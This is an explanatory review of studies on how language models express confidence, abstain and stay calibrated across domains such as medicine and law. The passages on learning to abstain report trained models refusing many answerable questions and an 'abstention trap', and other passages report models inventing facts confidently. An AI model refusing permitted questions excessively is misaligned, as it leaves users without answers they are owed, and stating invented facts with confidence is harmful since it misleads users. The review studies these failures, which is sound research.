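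This is compatible with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who measured accuracy. A model can forget facts and still be well calibrated if its confidence falls too. But it complicates the ablation, because a control model fine-tuned on known facts may also become overconfident. A medical copy could then be less confident than the control even if it is more confident than the base model. Wang and colleagues measured the probabilities of the models' generated answers, so the confidence they would express to users may differ.

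They also come close to a crossed design. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on the general trivia set HotpotQA and another on medical exam questions, then tested both in four domains:

| Test domain | Calibration error, trivia version | Calibration error, medical version | Accuracy, trivia version | Accuracy, medical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 22.9 | 18.1 | 55.8% | 51.7% |
| Economics | 18.4 | 14.1 | 67.8% | 59.2% |
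| Health | 20.0 | 16.5 | 68.7% | 59.2% |
| Law | 28.8 | 22.6 | 52.3% | 48.2% |

The medical version was less accurate than the trivia version in all four domains, even health, but its calibration error was also lower in each. If both versions were overconfident at every level of confidence, each version's mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the medical version was less confident than the trivia version by about 9 points in physics, 10 in law, and 13 in both economics and health.

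Lower accuracy could explain much of this. But even after subtracting a full point of confidence for each point of difference in accuracy, a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points remains in every domain, and it is smallest in health. That looks more like a general difference in confidence between the versions than an effect of medical training on medical questions. The trivia version was also trained on more examples (16,000 versus 10,000). Without the base model's results in the same four domains, the comparison can't show whether trivia training raised confidence or medical training lowered it.

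## What changes a model's confidence when its knowledge stays fixed?

Training usually changes both what a model knows and how it answers. An evaluator can avoid this by changing only the prompt, or by altering the model's internal activity while it answers. If confidence rises while the answers and their accuracy stay the same, new knowledge can't be the reason. Similar rises in medicine, law and mathematics would point to a general disposition.

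### The same answer from the model or from the user

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* keeps even the answer fixed. A chat model reads a conversation as turns by the user and turns by the assistant, which is the model's own role. The researchers put the same answer in either a user turn or an assistant turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they did this with all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong in both conditions.

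The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models stated their confidence as a percentage or chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. As a third, internal measure, the researchers used the probability a model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct.

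On MMLU, models were on average 18 points more confident in their "own" answers when they expressed confidence as percentages, 27 points when they used phrases and 16 points on the internal measure. Expected calibration error was also higher for these answers, by 18, 26 and 10 points respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

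On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 19.5-point gap is in the internal measure, while the largest average gap in stated confidence was 13.5 points. The 10.9-point gap on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, is in stated confidence.

The averages suggest a general disposition, but individual models vary a great deal. This table gives the gap in points when models used phrases:

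| Model | MMLU | MMLU without options | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 34 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 46 | 28 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Llama 3.1 8B has a large gap on every test, while Llama 3.1 70B has a small one. Qwen3 30B has the largest gap on MMLU but almost none on GSM8K, perhaps because it is already nearly certain of simple calculations and can't become much more confident. Llama 3.1 8B seems less consistent when confidence is given as a percentage, with a gap of 8 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K. The direction of the effect is general, but its size depends on the model, the test and the confidence scale.

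The researchers think models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turn because they assume they had grounds for giving those answers. In ordinary use this would be partly reasonable, since a model that gets 70% of four-option questions right does much better than the 25% expected from picking at random. But the MMLU test put all four options into the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen. The percentage prompt also used the words "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may explain some of the gap.

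Attributing answers to the user reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's turn.

### Estimating before answering, and playing a role

A model's confidence also depends on whether it has just answered the questions. Xu and colleagues compared their estimate-only method, which asks how many of ten questions a model could answer, with a version in which GPT-4o also answered them. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions:

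| Question set | Accuracy in both versions | Confidence when it also answered | Confidence when it only estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | 36% | 78% | 25% |

The same change in procedure lowered confidence by 3 points on one set and 53 on the other. The samples are small, since 100 questions produce only ten estimates, but a 53-point drop is very large.

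Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B play an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Accuracy on physics, chemistry and biology questions was similar in every role, but all three models gave much higher confidence estimates when playing an expert than when playing a layman.

The confidence prompt described a person, A, who was an expert or a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. Because it didn't ask about the model's own answers, the change in confidence is weaker evidence of a pure change in disposition than it seems. Predicting a higher score for an expert is sensible. The predicted scores don't match the actual ones because a model playing a layman still answers with everything it knows.

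Their demographic test is better evidence, because it told the model to be a person of a certain race, gender and age and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Accuracy again changed little. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores in every role, and more so as women than as men, while GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. The results for race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its results section describes Llama 3 70B as especially underconfident in that role. The persona results also combine several subjects, so they don't show whether a role changes confidence equally in each.

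### An internal signal and an instructed threshold

Kumaran and colleagues tested their two-stage account of abstention in four phases, using SimpleQA questions rewritten with four options. GPT-4o answered the questions without an option to abstain in the first phase and with one in the second. The researchers measured its internal confidence as the probability it gave to its first-phase choice, adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In the third phase, they changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. In the fourth, they told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

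When GPT-4o was given the option to abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. It became much more cautious, but its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, only about 5 points higher than before.

For the third phase, the researchers compared Gemma's activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity on 25 where the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. Adding the difference in activity instead of subtracting it cut Gemma's abstention rate from about two thirds to 7%, yet accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma therefore answered almost three times as many questions without gaining any knowledge.

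In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's decisions roughly followed the line

*T* = 1.80 × *C* − 97.6,

leaving out a term for question difficulty. *C* is its internal confidence from the first phase, in percent, and *T* is the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. If it had followed the instruction exactly, *T* would equal *C*. With an internal confidence of 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. When told to answer if it was more than 50% sure, it needed an internal confidence of about 82% to be as likely to answer as to abstain.

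The multiplier was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so the models weighted their own confidence very differently relative to the instruction. In the second phase, which had no stated threshold, the four models also differed in how often they abstained, from 27% to 82% of the questions.

Gemma hardly responded to the instructions written for GPT-4o, abstaining on less than 5% of questions until the confidence threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A model that hardly responds to one wording may therefore still be able to act on its confidence.

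The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. In all four models, this stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for internal confidence, although it was worse than internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, even the internal activity just before the answer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.59. A signal can therefore strongly influence whether a model answers even if it poorly predicts whether the answer is right.

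If the threshold is general, *T* should depend on *C* in the same way for legal and medical questions. Repeating the fourth phase with each of these sets, instead of one general set, would test this.

### Familiar names and a default refusal

A model might decline to answer by default and respond only when something in the question is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma models that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names made a model refuse questions about names it knew, while strengthening the one for known names made it invent facts about names it didn't know.

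Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another and describes a similar mechanism. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known one that he didn't write.

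This mechanism could combine a general default of declining with the model's familiarity with a particular name. Suppose a model declines to answer on any subject unless its familiarity with the name exceeds 5 on some internal scale. "Cefepime" scores 8 because the drug is common in medical text, so the model gives a dose for a child on dialysis, although it never learned that dose. An obscure statute scores 3, so the model declines, even if it has learned the relevant rule. Raising the threshold to 9 would prevent the invented dose, but also every correct answer about cefepime.

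Medical training could make drug names familiar faster than it teaches facts about the drugs. The model would then invent more answers in medicine, even though its default of declining to answer had not changed in any domain. An evaluator could test this by replacing a drug's usual name with a rare synonym. If the model knows the dose under both names but answers only when it sees the usual one, its decision to answer depends on the name's familiarity. A prompt that weakens the default, by contrast, should increase answers in law as well as medicine.

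Before some models begin to answer, their internal activity also seems to reflect how likely they are to succeed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of six models at the end of each trivia question. They subtracted each model's average activity on questions it got wrong from its average on those it got right, and used the resulting "correctness direction" to score new questions. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions had lower scores than questions the models attempted and got wrong, as we would expect if low internal confidence leads to abstention.

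### Do internal signs of correctness carry over between domains?

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the correctness direction is one example. If a probe trained in one domain also separates right from wrong answers in another, the model probably represents correctness similarly in both.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their trivia-trained probes on other questions. The ranges cover the six models:

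| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

The signal carried over to other kinds of fact and to simple sums, but hardly at all to problems that require several steps of reasoning. On the other factual sets, it also separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. The models therefore contained information about their likely success that their stated confidence didn't reflect, which suggests a problem of expression as well as knowledge.

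Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much less transfer. They trained classifiers to predict a model's wrong answers from the activity of its individual neurons, using five models and six domains. The average AUROC was 0.78 in the domain used for training and 0.56 in the others.

But Vaddi and Vaddi's domains also involved different tasks. The general questions were trivia, the financial task was to label the sentiment of sentences, and the coding task was to find security flaws. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that these subjects share a style of reasoning, but both tests were also multiple-choice. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so those neurons may be associated with errors without causing them.

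A probe can also fail to transfer because it has learned superficial clues. If a model's wrong trivia answers tend to be longer, a probe may learn to detect length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that label was accurate. Right and wrong answers received each label equally often, so length alone could not predict whether the label was accurate.

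In tests on three small models, these probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on one new set of factual questions, while conventional probes scored between 0.61 and 0.69. On another new set, these probes scored between 0.57 and 0.68, and conventional probes between 0.54 and 0.64. The balanced labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the two kinds of probe also read the model's activity at different points in the text.

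Training probes on several sets of questions can make a larger difference. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish right answers from common misconceptions, then tested them on science, common-sense and fact-checking questions. The average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. When they trained on several sets and tested on one they had left out, it rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Mistral 7B improved from 0.39 to 0.81. Its original score was below 0.5, which means the first probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones on the new questions. These tests measured how models represent the correctness of supplied answers, not how they judge answers they wrote themselves.

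A probe's results can also depend on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple positive statements in some early layers misclassified almost every negated statement, while probes from middle layers classified both kinds well. One probe's failure to transfer to a new kind of statement is therefore weak evidence that a model has no general signal of correctness.

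Successful transfer doesn't settle the question either, because AUROC doesn't measure calibration. A probe could rank answers equally well in law and medicine even if answers with the same score were right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. To detect this difference, an evaluator would need to compare accuracy at the same score in both domains.

### Prompt effects and trained traits

A prompt that changes a model's confidence doesn't necessarily show why the model was overconfident. Even if the prompt reduces overconfidence, the cause may be something other than the lack of that prompt.

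*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also compares the effects of training and prompting. The comparison uses the probabilities of the answer options, not the models' stated confidence. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error on MMLU was 6 points for the base versions. Instruction tuning raised it by 13 points without the chat format, and adding the chat format raised it by another 3. The position of an answer in the user's or assistant's turn can't explain the 13-point increase, because the prompts without the chat format had no separate turns.

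Training for conversation may also change the internal signals that probes detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four in Llama 3.3 70B, but didn't detect false answers given to please the user. Probes transferred between those answers and the other types much better in base models than in chat models. A signal that is fairly general after initial training may therefore become less general when developers turn the model into an assistant.

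To find out what training changed, an evaluator could have a base chat model and its medical fine-tune rate their confidence in the same medical and legal answers, with each answer shown once in the model's turn and once in the user's. If the fine-tune were 8 points more confident in both domains and both kinds of turn, medical training would seem to have raised its confidence generally. If it were more confident only in answers shown in its own turn, training would have increased its trust in its own answers but not in other people's.

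## Does training in honest uncertainty carry over from one domain to another?

Suppose a developer trains a model to state honest confidence on medical questions, without teaching it any medicine, then tests it on law. The model's confidence on legal questions should also change if overconfidence is a general disposition, but not if the model handles confidence separately in each domain.

A model's disposition can change without its calibration in law improving, however. Suppose that before training the model states 90% confidence in both subjects, and gets 60% right in medicine and 85% in law. Training in medicine teaches it to state 60%, and it then does the same in law. Its calibration error falls from 30 points to zero in medicine but rises from 5 points to 25 in law. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would conclude that the training had failed to transfer.

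### Training a model on its own consistency

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on three question sets: MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice, mostly with ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They trained some copies on one set and others on all three.

To build the training targets, the researchers asked the model each question ten times and counted how many of its answers matched the most common one. They then checked how often answers with that much agreement were right. On MMLU-Pro, for example, an answer given eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time, so the model would learn to give it with about 35% confidence. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

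GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error fell by 57 points on new questions from the training sets. On three sets it had not trained on, the error fell by only 3 points. AUROC rose by 0.17 on the training sets and 0.05 on the others. But the averages hide a good deal, as the results for copies trained on all three sets show:

| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini: accuracy before | GPT-4.1-mini: calibration error | Llama: accuracy before | Llama: calibration error |
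|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained) | 30% | 61 → 4 | 38% | 54 → 6 |
| GSM8K (trained) | 21% | 75 → 6 | 30% | 66 → 5 |
| TriviaQA (trained) | 49% | 42 → 8 | 64% | 27 → 8 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 81% | 10 → 18 | 80% | 8 → 18 |
| MetaMedQA (new, medicine) | 69% | 23 → 18 | 62% | 27 → 9 |
| LegalBench (new, law) | 58% | 33 → 20 | 56% | 34 → 8 |

Llama lost most of its calibration error in medicine and law, although it had trained on neither set. Both models got worse on TruthfulQA.

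### How a learned level of confidence can misfire

The training questions were unusually hard for the models. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, because these would have dominated the training. On TriviaQA, this cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers from 84% to 56%. The filter made the untrained model look more overconfident, so there was more overconfidence for training to correct. The model also learned from the remaining questions that low confidence is usually right.

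Low confidence is appropriate on MMLU-Pro but not on TruthfulQA. After training, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 18 points. Its mean confidence was therefore 60% if it was consistently underconfident, or 96% if it was consistently overconfident. The lower figure is more likely, since training had reduced its confidence elsewhere. Llama's training questions were easier for it, so the confidence level it learned may have been closer to its accuracy in medicine and law. That would help explain its better results there, though two models are too few to show this.

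The copies of GPT-4.1-mini that trained on a single set support the same explanation. Each cell gives the calibration error in points, with AUROC in brackets:

| Training set | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 (0.52) | 75 (0.53) | 41 (0.75) |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 (0.68) | 16 (0.61) | 4 (0.78) |
| GSM8K | 8 (0.62) | 4 (0.76) | 10 (0.71) |
| TriviaQA | 20 (0.55) | 38 (0.63) | 8 (0.83) |

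Training on one set and testing on another reduced calibration error by 43 points on average, compared with 53 points when training and testing used the same set, so about four fifths of the improvement in calibration carried over. AUROC rose by only 0.05 across sets, compared with 0.16 within them, so less than a third of the improvement in discrimination carried over.

Calibration can carry over this well without much understanding of the questions. A model that always stated 33% confidence would have calibration errors of 3, 12 and 16 points on these three sets, because its accuracy is low on all of them. Its error would be 48 points on TruthfulQA. The trained model did much better there, so it had learned more than to state a fixed number, but its confidence apparently didn't rise enough on easier questions.

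Training on TriviaQA cut GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, so its 38-point error on GSM8K doesn't come only from a change in how it expresses uncertainty.

In another experiment, the researchers used the raw agreement between answers as the target, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC stayed about the same, but calibration error was 27 points higher. Agreement was enough for the model to learn which answers to trust more, but it needed the answer key to learn how much to trust them. What it learned from the answer key depends on the training questions, because eight matching answers out of ten may mean 35% accuracy on one set and far more on another.

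### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

If a single internal sense of certainty controls all the confidence a model expresses to the user, training the model to use that sense in one task should help in another. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with their second task, in which the model picks the question it is more likely to answer correctly. They trained some copies of the model to choose the question with the more consistent answers.

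Training GPT-4.1-mini in one skill, comparing questions or rating single answers, did not reliably improve the other. On the three new sets, training it to compare questions didn't change its calibration error when rating single answers, and its AUROC fell by 0.02, a drop that could be due to chance. Training it to rate single answers didn't help it choose the question it would get right.

Training on ratings and comparisons together lowered GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on the new sets by a further 4 points and raised AUROC by 0.03, compared with training on ratings alone. Llama's ratings improved by similar amounts, but it was slightly worse at comparing questions than a copy trained only on comparisons. Joint training probably involved more examples, which could account for some of the gains.

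Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as distinct routines. That may describe what the training changed, but it doesn't show that the models have two separate signals of certainty. A model could have one signal and learn to express it as a number without learning to use it to choose between questions.

### Carrying a correction from one domain to another

An evaluator can also fit a correction in one domain and apply it in another without retraining the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models. In one version, they asked each question 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning and based the model's confidence on the share in the largest group. They then corrected that confidence:

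corrected confidence = σ(*w* × logit(confidence) + *b*)

Logit converts a probability to log-odds, and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. The correction has only two adjustable numbers, *w* and *b*, which the researchers chose using questions with known answers. Another language model then rewrote the answer with hedges to match the corrected confidence.

The table shows how much this reduced calibration error in the rewritten answers, as judged by a panel of language models standing in for readers:

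| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Yeh and colleagues found that every correction helped on every set. A correction fitted on another set worked almost as well as one fitted on the test set when the models were about equally overconfident on both. We would expect this if the correction mainly lowers confidence. The models weren't underconfident on any set, so the study couldn't test whether the correction would do harm in that case.

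Transfer to the same subject matter can seem good or bad depending on the answer format. On TruthfulQA, the models here wrote short answers and got 49% right, so a correction that lowered their confidence helped. Steyvers and colleagues used a two-option version, on which GPT-4.1-mini got 81% right, and training that lowered its confidence made its calibration worse.

The 62% reduction in the bottom row is doubtful. Yeh and colleagues also report it as 20.7 points, which implies a starting error of about 33 points, but their other results put the starting error on MMLU at about 21 points.

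### Rewards for stating honest confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and strengthens those that earn high rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misstated confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

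They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or mathematics, then tested it on other kinds of question. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the mathematics training with three models. The table gives calibration errors in points:

| Study, model and training set | Other domains: before training | Other domains: reward for correctness only | Other domains: calibration reward | Training domain: calibration reward |
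|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 40 | 46 | 21 | 3 |
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 45 | 49 | 25 | 10 |
| Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49 | 50 | 20 | 22 |
| Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34 | 48 | 22 | 16 |
| Lee, Llama-8B, mathematics | 44 | 53 | 28 | 29 |

The calibration reward lowered the error outside the training domain in every case. Damani and colleagues found much better calibration inside the training domain than outside it, but Lee and Lee found almost no difference in two of their three models. Lee and Lee's mathematics tests included hard competition problems, so a model may lose calibration as easily on harder questions within a subject as on questions from another subject.

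Lee and Lee's own method also has the model rate how sure it is of its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This reduced the errors in other domains to between 16 and 19 points. But for Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC in those domains rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. The model became much less confident on new subjects but could still barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

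The choice of training target also affects transfer. For *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and tested them on GSM8K. The original model supplied the answers, so accuracy couldn't change. The first copy was rewarded for confidence that matched whether each answer was right, and the second for confidence that matched a probability based on how much the model's answers varied in meaning. Both had an AUROC of 0.67 on GSM8K, but the first had a calibration error of 33 points and the second only 3. GSM8K was the only new test set, so the second copy's usual confidence may have matched its accuracy there by chance. Still, the result shows that poor calibration in a new domain doesn't necessarily mean the model has a separate mechanism for that domain.

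### Learning when to abstain

A model can also learn a rule for abstaining. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. They used the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues suggest, in which the penalty for an error depends on a stated confidence threshold. They then tested the model on Natural Questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

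The caution carried over to the new questions. The original model answered 57% of them, while four versions trained in slightly different ways answered between 10% and 23%. But about half of those answers were wrong, and a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

The original model's higher error rate on Natural Questions explains much of this apparent failure to transfer. It got 74% of its answers wrong there and 43% wrong on TriviaQA. The best trained version gave 35% as many right answers as the original and 11% as many wrong ones on Natural Questions, compared with 47% and 18% on TriviaQA. Training therefore filtered out wrong answers about as selectively on both sets, but they made up a larger share of the remaining answers on Natural Questions because the original model had more wrong answers there.

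Terven and colleagues also trained a separate selector on TriviaQA to judge the original model's answers. On Natural Questions, it raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79, a larger gain than on TriviaQA. Even so, 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 14.5% on TriviaQA. The grader marked some valid answers wrong because they weren't on its list, so these error rates are somewhat too high. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so this is an easier test of transfer than moving from trivia to law.

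Caution that carries over to a new domain can become excessive. On Natural Questions, the best trained version reduced wrong answers from 42% of all questions to 5%, but right answers also fell, from 15% to 5%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a milder side effect. Its model learned to abstain through reinforcement learning and improved most in mathematics, which was closest to its training. On general knowledge, the model refused unanswerable questions much more often, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell slightly.

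Refusal can also become hard to reverse during training. Many methods train a model by comparing several of its responses to the same question. If the model abstains every time, all the rewards are the same, so the comparison provides no signal for changing its behaviour. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which analyses this kind of collapse, cites reports of an "abstention trap".

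### Can overconfidence spread in the same way?

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to state low confidence. In all five cases in the table of rewards above, this training raised calibration error outside the training domain. The clearest case is the HotpotQA model of Damani and colleagues, whose accuracy on other subjects barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100%. Forgetting can't explain this rise, so narrow training seems to have made the model more confident in general.

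Two of Lee and Lee's models lost 4 to 5 points of accuracy on other subjects, which could explain part of the increase in error. None of these experiments trained a model on confidently worded text in a single subject, so they don't show whether a confident writing style would also spread to other subjects.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) shows that overconfident training targets can worsen calibration. Four small models worked through 500 questions from each of four sets in turn: GSM8K, MMLU, school science and TruthfulQA. As they did so, the researchers adjusted each model's confidence towards its own judgment of whether its answer was true, compared with the alternatives. Over all 2,000 questions, calibration error fell by between 56% and 78%. When the researchers instead used agreement between ten answers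 as the target for one model, its calibration error rose from 17 points to 43. Agreement overstated the model's accuracy, and training towards it made the model's confidence overstate its accuracy too.

Each adjustment carried over to later sets. In three of the models, calibration on the science questions became slightly worse after training on mathematics and MMLU, but not when the sets were in other orders. With the sets in reverse order, the overall improvement ranged from 16% to 60%. An evaluator who trains a model on several domains in sequence should therefore vary the order before attributing a difference to the domains.

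### Too little variety, or separate mechanisms?

Weak transfer may reflect narrow training rather than separate mechanisms. A model that has seen only hard questions can learn to state low confidence without learning when high confidence is justified. It would need to see easy and hard questions from several subjects to learn when each level of confidence is appropriate.

Steyvers and colleagues found some evidence that training on more varied questions carries over better. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. After training on one question set, its choices on the other two sets matched the consistency of its answers no better than before, on average. After training on all three, agreement rose by 0.07 (on the AUROC scale) on sets not used in training, including medicine and law. But the broader training also used three times as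 many pairs of questions, and the researchers tested it on different sets.

A fairer test would keep the number of training questions fixed. One copy of a model could train on 3,000 medical questions and another on 500 questions from each of six subjects, with the same mix of easy and hard questions. Both would then answer questions about law, a subject neither had trained on. If the second copy was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, the first copy's weak transfer would be due to a lack of variety in its training questions. If both did equally badly while a copy trained on law did well, it would be more likely that the model relies on separate mechanisms for different subjects.

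The explanation based on variety seems convincing for calibration, because much of the apparent failure comes from models applying a learned level of confidence where their accuracy is different. It is harder to explain the smaller gains in discrimination that way. But Terven and colleagues' selector improved discrimination on a second set after training on only one, so the smaller gains don't clearly point to a separate mechanism for each domain.
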